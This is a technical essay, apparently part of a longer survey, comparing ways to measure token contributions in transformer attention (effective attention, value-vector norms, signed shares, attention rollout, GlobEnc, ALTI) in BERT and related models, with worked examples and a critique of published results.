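The classifier had an F1 of 0.86 on the hand-labelled maps, all of which showed standard attention. Its training data therefore included no negative weights, and Sun and Marasović don't report labelling any effective maps by hand to check the classifier on them. Some of the maps it classified as "block" may have been unlike anything in its training data.

It also put 38.5% of the standard attention maps for SST-2 in the block class, which is odd because each SST-2 input is a single sentence and Kovaleva and colleagues defined blocks for inputs with two. For MRPC, the heterogeneous share under standard attention is 39.8% in the table above, but Kovaleva and colleagues had reported 32%. Sun and Marasović used the same classifier, so retraining BERT with slightly different settings can apparently move a share by several points.

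There may also be a copying error. The standard-attention figures for RTE and QNLI are identical except for the block share, which is 4.5% for RTE and 4.7% for QNLI. Two datasets are very unlikely to agree this closely by chance. The QNLI row is probably the wrong one, because its figures add up to 100.3, and rounding five percentages to one decimal place can't change their total by more than 0.25. The RTE figures add up to 100.1, which rounding can explain. It would be better to leave the QNLI comparison out until someone corrects the row.

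### Whether the texts included padding

A bigger problem is that most of these texts seem too short to have a null space. Brunner and colleagues give an average of 58 tokens for MRPC development pairs, and even that may be too high, since their total of 21,723 tokens for 408 pairs is about 53 per pair. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (2025) gives an average of 53.2 for the MRPC training set, with three quarters of the inputs at 62 tokens or fewer. For STS-B, it gives an average of 27.8, with three quarters at 31 or fewer. SST-2 sentences average 26 tokens, according to *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers* (2021).

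With a head dimension of 64, effective attention should equal standard attention for nearly all such texts, so the classifier should give the same answer for both. But for the STS-B percentages to change as they did, at least 34% of the maps must have changed class. If the test texts are about as long as the training texts, far fewer than a quarter of them have more than 64 tokens. For MRPC, at least 30% of the maps must have changed class, but at most a quarter of the training pairs have more than 64 tokens.

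Padding would explain how so many maps could change, because it gives even a short text a null space. Sun and Marasović don't mention padding, but they used the default settings of Hugging Face's Transformers library. In version 2.5.0, the library's function for preparing GLUE texts padded each one to the maximum length. A later Hugging Face training script, *run glue*, also does this by default, with a maximum of 128 tokens.

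The running times are another clue. Sun and Marasović list the sizes of the GLUE test sets, but dividing their times by these sizes gives times per text that vary more than tenfold. GLUE doesn't publish its test labels, so researchers often evaluate on the development sets instead, and the times fit those much better:

| Task | Development texts | Seconds per text, standard | Seconds per text, effective |
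|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 0.105 | 0.209 |
| MRPC | 408 | 0.110 | 0.213 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.116 | 0.229 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 0.116 | 0.235 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.121 | 0.232 |

An average MRPC pair is about twice as long as an average SST-2 sentence, yet it took slightly less time to process. Padding every text to 128 tokens would make the times nearly equal, but a large fixed overhead per text could do the same, so the times don't establish whether the texts were padded.

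Sun and Marasović therefore probably included padding when they computed effective attention, but this is an inference. Padding also doesn't explain everything, because the SST-2 percentages hardly changed even though SST-2 sentences are about as short as STS-B pairs. If the inference is right, much of the change in the table could come from padding, and repeating the experiment on the real tokens alone would show much smaller differences on MRPC and STS-B.

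The Wikipedia results don't have this problem. If Brunner and colleagues had included padding up to 128 tokens, their short passages would also have had a null space, and the correlation would not have been 1. Their finding that the [SEP] peak disappears is therefore more trustworthy, though it covers only passages of up to 128 tokens.

### Linguistic patterns and later work

Even with the padding removed, a map that looks more linguistic is not necessarily more faithful. Sun and Marasović show an RTE example in which standard attention highlights [SEP], while effective attention highlights every mention of "antibiotics", the noun that "new" modifies. The effective attention map is easier to interpret, but repeated mentions of a word are likely to have similar value vectors, and the projection evens out the weights on such tokens whether or not the head read from all of them.

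Kovaleva and colleagues found a linguistic pattern that BERT didn't seem to need. In pretrained BERT, two of the 144 heads gave unusually large weights to pairs of semantically connected words, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". The researchers disabled each of these heads in the models trained on GLUE tasks by making all its weights equal, and accuracy didn't fall on any task. This doesn't prove that the connection was useless, because another head may have supplied the same information. A claim that effective attention reveals the features BERT relies on needs a test of this kind, and neither comparison includes one.

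Nobody appears to have repeated the comparisons of token types or map patterns on another model. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated only the correlation with text length. Naim and Asher tested no transformers and wrote only that they expected their results to carry over. The published evidence on how effective attention changes the reading of a trained transformer is limited to BERT-base and inputs of at most 128 tokens.

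## Measuring the size of each token's contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a norm-based measure, which uses the length of the vector that each token adds to the head's output instead of correcting the attention weights. It works on texts of any length and never moves one token's score to another. Its faults mostly come from reducing a vector to a single number.

### The length of the weighted vector

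For a token with hidden vector $x_j$, Kobayashi and colleagues write the projected value vector as

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O,$$

where $b_V$ is the value bias and $W_O$ is the head's own block of the output projection. The head's projected output is then $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and token $j$'s score is the length of its term in this sum:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|.$$

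"Norm" is the mathematical term for length. Here it is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The score is also the exact result of an intervention. If we set token $j$'s value vector (bias included) to zero and hold the weights fixed, every other term stays the same, so

$$\Big\|\, y_i - \sum_{m \ne j} \alpha_{im} f(x_m) \Big\| = \|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|.$$

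The norm is therefore the distance that the head's output moves. Standard attention gave these distances in an earlier example only because every value vector had length 1. Norms give them for vectors of any length. Like standard attention, norms don't predict the effect of deleting a token outright.

The length has to be measured after the output projection, because lengths before it are partly arbitrary. Doubling every entry of $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ doubles the lengths before the projection without changing the head's output. TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, has a function in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* that rewrites the two matrices in a more convenient equivalent form. In the three-token example from the first section, the weighted vectors have lengths 0.35, 0.6 and 0.4 before the projection and 0.79, 0.85 and 0.80 after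 it, so token 2's vector is clearly the longest before the projection but only slightly the longest after it. Some practical methods still use lengths from before the projection. *DepthKV* (2026), which discards stored keys and values to save memory, tests a score that multiplies a token's accumulated attention by the length of its value vector.

For a layer with several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's weighted vectors from all the heads and take the length of the sum. If two heads add opposite vectors from the same token, the token's score for the layer can be close to zero even though its score in each head is large.

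### One row under three measures

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first token has a short value vector. To keep the numbers simple, assume the output projection leaves the vectors unchanged.

| Token | Value vector | Standard attention | Effective attention | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.08 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.10 |
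| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

The output is (0.18, 0.10). Both alternatives rank token 1 last because its value vector is short. Token 1's norm is 0.8 times 0.1, or 0.08. Effective attention is the shortest row of weights that gives the same output, and token 2 can supply the first coordinate with a tenth of the weight that token 1 needs. The projection therefore lowers token 1's weight by 0.782, to 0.018, and raises token 2's by 0.078, to 0.178.

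A norm depends only on the token's own weight and vector, so it can't move weight like this. An effective weight depends on the head's whole output, through the formula $a^{\perp}_j = z\,(V^\top V)^{+} v_j^\top$ given earlier. In this example $V^\top V$ is almost the identity matrix, so each effective weight is nearly the dot product of the output with the token's value vector. Token 2 has the largest effective weight because its vector is long and points mostly the same way as the output, and part of that output came from token 1.

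Zeroing token 1's value vector moves the output by 0.08, and zeroing token 2's moves it by 0.10. Effective attention gives token 2 ten times the score of token 1, which badly misrepresents what each token supplied. Effective attention and the norms can also rank tokens in opposite orders. In the previous section's example, where a head gave [SEP] a weight of 0.9, effective attention is 0.027 for [SEP] and 0.137 for each word, while the norms are 0.127 for [SEP] and 0.05 for each word.

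#### Kobayashi and colleagues' own comparison

Kobayashi and colleagues describe effective attention as similar to their own norm-based method, since both discount weights that don't affect the output. They say that Brunner and colleagues wanted more accurate weights, while their own goal was to describe the whole attention mechanism. They also say that effective attention treats a weight as either cancelled or not, whereas norms include the scale of the vectors.

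They also object that effective attention differs from standard attention only on longer inputs, while norms differed from it on both short and long ones.

The objection about length is the stronger one. If token 1's value vector in the table were (0, 0, 0.1), and the other two vectors had a zero added as a third entry, the three would be linearly independent. Effective attention would then give token 1 its full weight of 0.8, although the token adds a vector of length only 0.08. The description of effective attention as all-or-nothing is less accurate. In the table, effective attention reduces a weight from 0.8 to 0.018 because of the vectors' lengths, but it can do this only when the null space contains a nonzero vector.

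Sun and Marasović mention another advantage of norms, which is that they avoid the costly singular value decomposition.

### The separator token as a "no-op"

The norm-based measure helps explain why BERT gives so much attention to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], even though only about 2 of the 128 tokens in most of their passages are [SEP]. They considered whether [SEP] might collect information about its whole segment for other tokens to use. If so, its attention should spread across the segment, but more than 90% of it goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

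They hypothesize that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op" when its usual function doesn't apply. For instance, in the head where direct objects attend to their verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

To test this, they calculated how much BERT's training loss would change with a small change to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, these gradients were very small for [SEP], and they concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's output. The value vectors offer a likely explanation. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's projected output, the gradient with respect to one weight is

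$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g \cdot f(x_j),$$

which is small whenever $f(x_j)$ is short, however large the weight is.

The conclusion goes a little too far, though, because this gradient treats each weight as free to change alone. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so any weight that leaves [SEP] has to go to other tokens. In the table above, moving 0.5 of the weight from token 1 to token 2 changes the output from (0.18, 0.10) to (0.63, 0.10). A token with a short vector may add very little itself, but the weight on it keeps the other tokens' contributions small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes this argument for another kind of language model. The head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths, so a large weight on short vectors forces the output to be short. (Attention sinks in large language models raise the same issue.)

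#### Norms in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths directly in pretrained BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' data, averaging 122 tokens each. [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas had large attention weights, as before, but their contributions, measured by norm, were generally small. The rank correlation between a weight $\alpha$ and the length $\|f(x)\|$ was −0.69 for [SEP], so large weights tended to go with short vectors. It was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

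Their appendix instead describes these figures as correlations between the weight and the length of the *weighted* vector, which is probably a mistake. The weighted length is the weight times $\|f(x)\|$, and weights usually vary far more than $\|f(x)\|$ does, so for ordinary tokens its correlation with the weight would be strongly positive, not −0.06.

The −0.69 correlation also pools all 144 heads. It may mostly reflect heads that attend heavily to [SEP] having short [SEP] vectors, rather than the vector shrinking within a head as its weight rises. The difference between heads is enough for the "no-op" hypothesis, since a head with a short [SEP] vector can put its weight there whenever it has little to add. The norms therefore support the hypothesis well, although they don't show what would happen if someone removed [SEP].

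#### Frequent words

[SEP], periods and commas are very common in BERT's training data, so Kobayashi and colleagues also checked whether vector length depends on word frequency. They ranked words from most to least frequent and averaged each token's attention weights and vector lengths over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors, but only 0.06 with attention weight. They concluded that BERT reduces the contribution of frequent words by adjusting the lengths of their vectors rather than their attention weights.

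Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. So the weights also tend to be somewhat larger for rarer words, and the difference between the two measures is smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests.

The norms in a head typically vary by about 22% around their average, though in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A 22% difference rarely changes the order of two ordinary words unless their attention weights are already close. Taking norms into account should therefore affect how we interpret special tokens and punctuation much more than how ordinary words rank.

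### Word alignment in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested norms against human judgments of which words in a German sentence correspond to which words in its English translation. They trained six-layer translation transformers on proceedings of the European Parliament. The decoder has heads that attend to the German sentence, with one row of weights for each English token. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest norm, then compared these choices with human alignments using the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement.

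A row can be matched to either the English word the decoder has just read or the one it predicts next. When the decoder has just read "a" and is about to write "student", heads in the early layers tend to attend to "ein", which matches the input word, and heads in later layers to "Schüler", which matches the output word. The table gives the error in the best layer for each setting, averaged over five training runs.

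| Setting | Heads per layer | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with input word | 4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Match with input word | 8 | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| Match with output word | 4 | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Match with output word | 8 | 49.3 | 43.4 |

Norms did better in all four comparisons, and also when averaged over all layers. In the input setting, they beat the word-alignment program fast_align (28.4 error) but not GIZA++ (21.0), another program of that kind. Earlier attempts had looked much worse. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) reported errors well above 50% from averaging all the attention weights of a model that translates in one direction.

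Most of the improvement over those attempts comes from choosing the right layer and matching the input word, since the weights alone reach an error of 29.8 that way. Choosing the best layer normally requires human alignments, but Kobayashi and colleagues also tried the layer with the largest average norm, which can be found without them. That layer did just as well in the input setting, with an error of 25.0, but far worse in the output setting, with an error of 83.0.

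The gap between weights and norms seems to come mainly from the token that marks the end of the German sentence. Like [SEP], it tends to receive large weights but has short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues kept it as a candidate and counted any word matched with it as unaligned, so excluding it might give weights much of the improvement that norms give. The method of combining heads may also matter, because adding up weighted vectors gives more influence to heads with larger outputs, while adding up weights counts every head equally.

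A lower alignment error also doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that translation models put weight on uninformative source tokens to regulate how much a prediction depends on the source sentence versus the translation so far. A weight on the end token can therefore count as an alignment error even when it accurately reflects what the model did.

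#### A test with known cue words

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) provides a more direct test of what a model needs. It uses sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the correct form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do", not "does". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, which it could hardly have done without using the cue.

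In the hidden word's row, standard attention highlighted the cue less than random scores did, while norms did much better. This is good evidence for preferring norms to standard attention in BERT, and it doesn't depend on human judgments about translation. The test did not include Brunner and colleagues' effective attention.

### Contributions that cancel

Norms ignore direction, so they can't show when two contributions cancel. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a weight of 0.45 each. Each weighted vector has a norm of 0.45, which is how far the output moves if only that token is zeroed. But the two vectors sum to zero, so zeroing both tokens doesn't change the output.

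Cunningham and Cirone address this by measuring how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)}{\|y_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|y_i\|}\,\cos\big(y_i, f(x_j)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The signed shares sum to 1, and a token whose contribution points against the output gets a negative share. For a whole layer, the layer's attention output replaces $y_i$.

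Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead score each token by how close its vector is to the output vector. Closer vectors score higher, and a vector scores zero if its distance from the output is greater than the output's length. They designed this score for a sum that includes the residual path, but it can also be calculated for a single head.

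The next table compares the measures for a head with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and value vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The output is (0.1, 0.1).

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Norm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Effective attention | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| Signed share | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Distance-based share | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective attention keeps only what remains after tokens 1 and 2 cancel, and divides it between them. The signed shares show both contributions and can be added, so tokens 1 and 2 together supply half of the output (2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5). Norms can't be added this way. The distance-based measure assigns token 1 a contribution of zero because its vector overshoots the output, although zeroing that vector would change the output more than zeroing either of the others.

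A token's signed share can also be zero even when the token strongly affects the output. If tokens 1 and 2 had equal weights, the output would be at right angles to both vectors and each share would be zero, yet zeroing either contribution would move the output a long way. The shares describe how the actual output is made up, while a contribution's norm measures how far the output would move without it.

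Cancellation is probably common in large models. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the cosine between a token's projected value vector and the layer's output averaged about 0.012, so many vectors must oppose the output. With the first token excluded, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in the signed shares, weight times the vector's relative length explained 58%, and weight times the cosine explained 83%. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the signed share includes the cosine by definition. But in their token-removal experiments, the absolute values of the signed shares also predicted the damage better than norms did, and norms predicted it better than weights.

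The BERT results may be affected as well. Kobayashi and colleagues compared types of token by adding up the norms within each type, and an average passage has over 100 ordinary tokens. If 100 tokens each add a vector of length 0.01 in unrelated directions, the norms sum to 1, but the combined vector is only about 0.1 long. The two [SEP] tokens may therefore supply a larger share of the output than their share of the summed norms.

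### A vector common to all values

Norms also depend on any vector that all the value vectors share, such as the value bias. As noted earlier, a shared vector shifts the output by the same amount whatever the weights are, but the norm-based measure includes it in every token's contribution.

In the example with value vectors (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding a bias of (1, 0) to each vector changes the weighted norms from 0.08, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.88, 0.20 and 0.14. Token 1 moves from last place to first, although the attention weights and the differences between the value vectors stay the same.

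The bias is sometimes too large to ignore. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) set the value biases of RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, to zero. Some entries in the model's final hidden vectors changed by more than 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues left out the output bias because a fixed vector is irrelevant to interactions between tokens. The same argument applies to the value bias, which they kept. *DecompX* (2023) notes the same choice, keeping the value bias but not the output bias, in earlier methods that split a layer's output into contributions from tokens.

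Software can also change the norms. By default, TransformerLens moves the value biases into the output bias when it processes a model's weights, which changes the norms but not the model's predictions. Anyone reporting norms should therefore say whether the norms include the value biases, and it is usually better to exclude them.

Even without the bias, the value vectors may still share a large average. One could subtract that average and measure $\alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j) - \bar f\|$, where $\bar f$ is the mean of the projected value vectors. This is the distance the output moves if we replace the token's vector with the average. Which measure is better depends on whether removing a token should mean replacing its vector with zeros or with the average.

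### Which length to use

Euclidean length squares each entry, so a few large entries can dominate it. The vector (3, 0, 0, 0) has a Euclidean length of 3, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has a length of 2. Manhattan length adds up the absolute values instead, so the first vector still has a length of 3 but the second has a length of 4. Ferrando and colleagues prefer Manhattan distance because transformer vectors often have a few dimensions with unusually large values.

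One test compared the Manhattan and Euclidean versions of the distance-based measure by removing the highest-scoring tokens from a text and recording how much the predicted probability fell. On film review sentences, the average fall with RoBERTa was 0.269 for Manhattan distance and 0.230 for Euclidean distance. With BERT, the falls were 0.317 and 0.300, and there was almost no difference on a grammar task. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested a distance-based measure on 508 sentence pairs with human alignments, and its average error was at least 2.6 points lower than that of earlier methods, including norms. The methods differ in how they treat direction as well as in the type of length they use, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

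General-purpose measures of vector length don't reflect how later parts of the model use the output. For instance, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so a contribution that adds the same number to every entry disappears at the next normalization, regardless of its length.

Effective attention doesn't require choosing how to measure length, because it stays the same when an invertible projection stretches or mixes the output's coordinates. If the projection in the three-measure example made the second coordinate ten times larger, token 3's norm would rise from 0.10 to 1.0, but its effective weight would still be 0.100. This invariance is a disadvantage for someone who wants to know how much token 3 changed the output.

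## Adding the residual path and the rest of the layer

A measure computed only within a head can't determine how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, because that also depends on the length of the token's old vector, which the residual path adds. To prove this for a pre-norm model, we can multiply one hidden vector $x_i$ by ten. The heads receive a normalized copy, which doesn't change, so the heads' attention weights, value vectors, effective attention and norms all stay the same. But the residual path now carries a vector ten times as long, so the context makes up a much smaller part of the result.

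Whole-layer measures therefore include the residual path, and some include the normalization and the feed-forward layer as well. Most of them then combine the layers to trace a late vector back to the input words. (Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, also covers a whole layer, but by intervention.)

### A position is no longer a word

An analysis has to combine layers because attention in a late layer goes to positions, and by then the vector at position $j$ is a mixture of many words. Brunner and colleagues studied this mixture in BERT-base, using sentence pairs from MRPC.

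Their finding that hidden vectors largely keep the identity of their input token is based on a lookup test. They trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to input vectors, then looked for the input vector in the same text that was nearest to the map's output. In the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. Without a trained map, hidden vectors stayed close to their inputs only up to about the fourth layer.

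That result is weaker than it sounds. The lookup only has to tell a token apart from the few dozen others in its text, so a small trace of the original word is enough. To measure how much of the word is left, Brunner and colleagues used hidden token attribution. It takes the gradient of a hidden vector $e_j^l$ (position $j$, layer $l$) with respect to each input vector $x_i$, and turns the lengths into shares:

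$$c_{i,j}^{\,l} = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_k\|}.$$

The median share of a token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. A token's own input was still usually the largest single contributor, but another token contributed more at 30% of positions in the last two layers. So the label "word $j$" on a late-layer attention plot gives the right position, but by this measure word $j$ itself typically accounts for only about a tenth of the content there.

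Making attention sparse, so that most weights are exactly zero, doesn't solve this. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found only a weak relationship between inputs and the internal vectors at the same positions, with or without sparse attention. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they tested LSTMs and transformers on film reviews and topic classification, and sparse attention agreed less with other importance measures than standard attention did.

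*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for sparsity, making a pretrained model's attention sparse without raising the pretraining loss. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. This leaves fewer connections to follow, but each one still starts from a mixed vector.

### Attention rollout

The simplest way to trace a late vector back to the input is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed. It averages a layer's attention matrices over the heads to get $\bar A$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual path, and multiplies the layers together:

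$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from input word $j$ to final position $i$. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Abnar and Zuidema write the layer as $X + \bar A X = (\bar A + I)X$, where $X$ holds the hidden vectors, and then halve $\bar A + I$ so that each row sums to 1. Nobody measured the resulting weight of 0.5 on the residual path. The formula treats the heads as averaging the hidden vectors, as if the value matrix and output projection did nothing. If those matrices shrink the vectors, the residual path should get more than half the weight.

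They also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from a position down to each word. It is much slower than rollout because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while they estimate that rollout's grows with the square.

To test both, they trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" symbol and recorded the change in the predicted probability. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the scores in the [CLS] row.

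| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout does far better than standard attention in the last layer, but standard attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout over all six layers, presumably because positions in the first layer still correspond to words. Rollout's advantage over last-layer attention was also much smaller on a more ordinary model, DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SST-2. There, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for standard attention in the last layer.

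### Changing the residual share

A two-token example shows how much the result depends on the 0.5. Suppose token 1 has attention weights (0.2, 0.8) in both layers, and token 2 has (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1. We want to know how much each token contributes to position 1 after both layers.

With a residual share of 0.5, token 1's row becomes $0.5 \times (0.2, 0.8) + 0.5 \times (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.4)$. With a share of 0.8, it becomes $0.2 \times (0.2, 0.8) + 0.8 \times (1, 0) = (0.84, 0.16)$. Word 2 has two paths to position 1, one that crosses in the first layer and one that crosses in the second.

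| | Residual share 0.5 | Residual share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1's row, both layers | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.84, 0.16) |
| Token 2's row, layer 1 | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.12, 0.88) |
| Word 2, moving in layer 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.84 × 0.16 ≈ 0.134 |
| Word 2, moving in layer 2 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.16 × 0.88 ≈ 0.141 |
| Word 2 in total | 0.52 | 0.275 |
| Word 1 in total | 0.48 | 0.725 |

The attention weights are the same in both columns, but a different word is more important in each. The effect also compounds with depth. Over 12 layers, the path that stays on the residual connection throughout has a weight of $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%, if the residual share is fixed at 0.5, and about 7% if the share is 0.8.

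### How much context BERT mixes in

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the share instead of assuming it, by extending their norm-based analysis to cover the attention step, the residual path and the layer normalization that follows in BERT.

Normalization looks like an obstacle because it isn't linear. However, once the model has processed a text, the standard deviation $s(y)$ of the complete vector $y = \sum_j y_j$ is a known number. The rest splits exactly into one term per token:

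$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

This describes how the actual output is made up. It doesn't predict the effect of removing a token, which would also change $s(y)$.

They then add up the terms from all the other tokens to get one context vector $c_i$. The token's own term $p_i$ combines the residual path with the attention the token gives itself. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

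$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}.$$

Their averages over Wikipedia texts depend heavily on what the measure includes:

| Included in the measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the attention step | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with a fixed residual half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms with the residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
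| Norms with the residual path and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Almost all of a token's new vector appears to come from other tokens when only the attention weights are considered, but less than a fifth does when the whole attention block is included. A ratio of 18.8% means the context vector is about 23% as long as the token's own vector. Rollout's fixed share of one half therefore overstates the mixing in each layer by more than a factor of two, and the residual share of 0.8 in the worked example is close to BERT's real average.

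Kobayashi and colleagues found several reasons for the low ratio. The value matrix and output projection tend to shrink vectors in BERT-base (to about 0.88 of their length by a rough estimate), heads put much of their weight on tokens with short vectors, and the learned scaling in the normalization favours the residual part. The ratio was 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large, so the same correction can't be used for every model. It also varies within a model. In the middle and late layers of BERT-base, it was 19–30% for [MASK], the symbol that replaces a hidden word, compared with 15–20% overall. This makes sense because BERT has to predict the hidden word from its context.

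#### Reconciling the two estimates of mixing

These figures seem to contradict those from hidden token attribution, in which a token's own input accounts for less than a third of its vector after one layer. Among other differences between the methods, hidden token attribution uses gradients, which ignore how large the inputs are and include effects on the attention weights and the feed-forward layer.

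The two methods also combine contributions differently, which could explain much of the gap by itself. Hidden token attribution adds up the lengths of the individual contributions, while the mixing ratio adds the vectors first and then measures the length. Suppose a token contributes a vector of length 1 to its own position, and 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.04 in unrelated directions. The 57 lengths add up to 2.28, so the token's own share is 30%. But the vector sum of those 57 contributions is only about 0.30 long, which gives a mixing ratio of 23%.

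The context vector is short, and it also draws on many tokens. For a single layer, the mixing ratio is the better measure of how far attention moved a vector. A low ratio still allows heavy mixing over a whole model, since twelve layers that each keep 81.2% leave about 8% if we simply multiply the shares.

### GlobEnc and ALTI

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) applies rollout to measured contributions. For each layer, it calculates the length of every token's contribution after the attention step, both residual paths and both normalizations, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. It leaves out the feed-forward layer's own output because that layer's nonlinear function doesn't split into one term per token.

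They compared several versions on BERT-base after training it for each task. The table gives each version's average rank correlation with gradient times input, a gradient-based importance score. Every version used rollout.

| Layer measure used in rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
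| Norms, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual path | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same plus the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

MNLI is a natural language inference task, and HateXplain is a hate speech detection task. Replacing the fixed half with a measured share helps on all three tasks, whether the measure uses weights or norms. Chaining the layers also helps. On SST-2, GlobEnc's layer measure has a correlation of 0.41 when taken from the last layer alone and 0.77 after rollout.

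The collapse in the fifth row shows that including more of the layer doesn't always improve a measure. In both of BERT's normalizations, a few entries of the learned scaling have extreme values, and Modarressi and colleagues found that the extremes in one tend to offset those in the other. A measure that stops between the two normalizations leaves a few vector entries greatly enlarged or reduced, which distorts the lengths.

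ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, covers the attention step, residual path and first normalization. It uses the distance-based score that the previous section applied to a single head. If $T_{ij}$ is token $j$'s contribution and $y_i$ is the block's output, the score is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1\right)},$$

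where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is Manhattan length. These scores are never negative and each row sums to 1, so rollout can multiply them across layers.

The zero in the formula matters more once the residual path is included. Suppose a token's own term is (4, 0) and another token contributes (1, 1), so the output is (5, 1). The scores are 2/3 and 1/3. If the other token contributes (−1, 1) instead, the output is (3, 1). The distance between the output and that token's contribution is 4, which equals the output's length, so the token's score is zero. ALTI can therefore give no score to a token that partly erases what was at a position, and rollout cannot restore it.

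Even so, ALTI did well in the token-removal test from the previous section, in which Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of each text. The table gives the average fall in probability, so higher is better. SVA is a verb-agreement task, and integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Method (BERT) | SST-2 | IMDB | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
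| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

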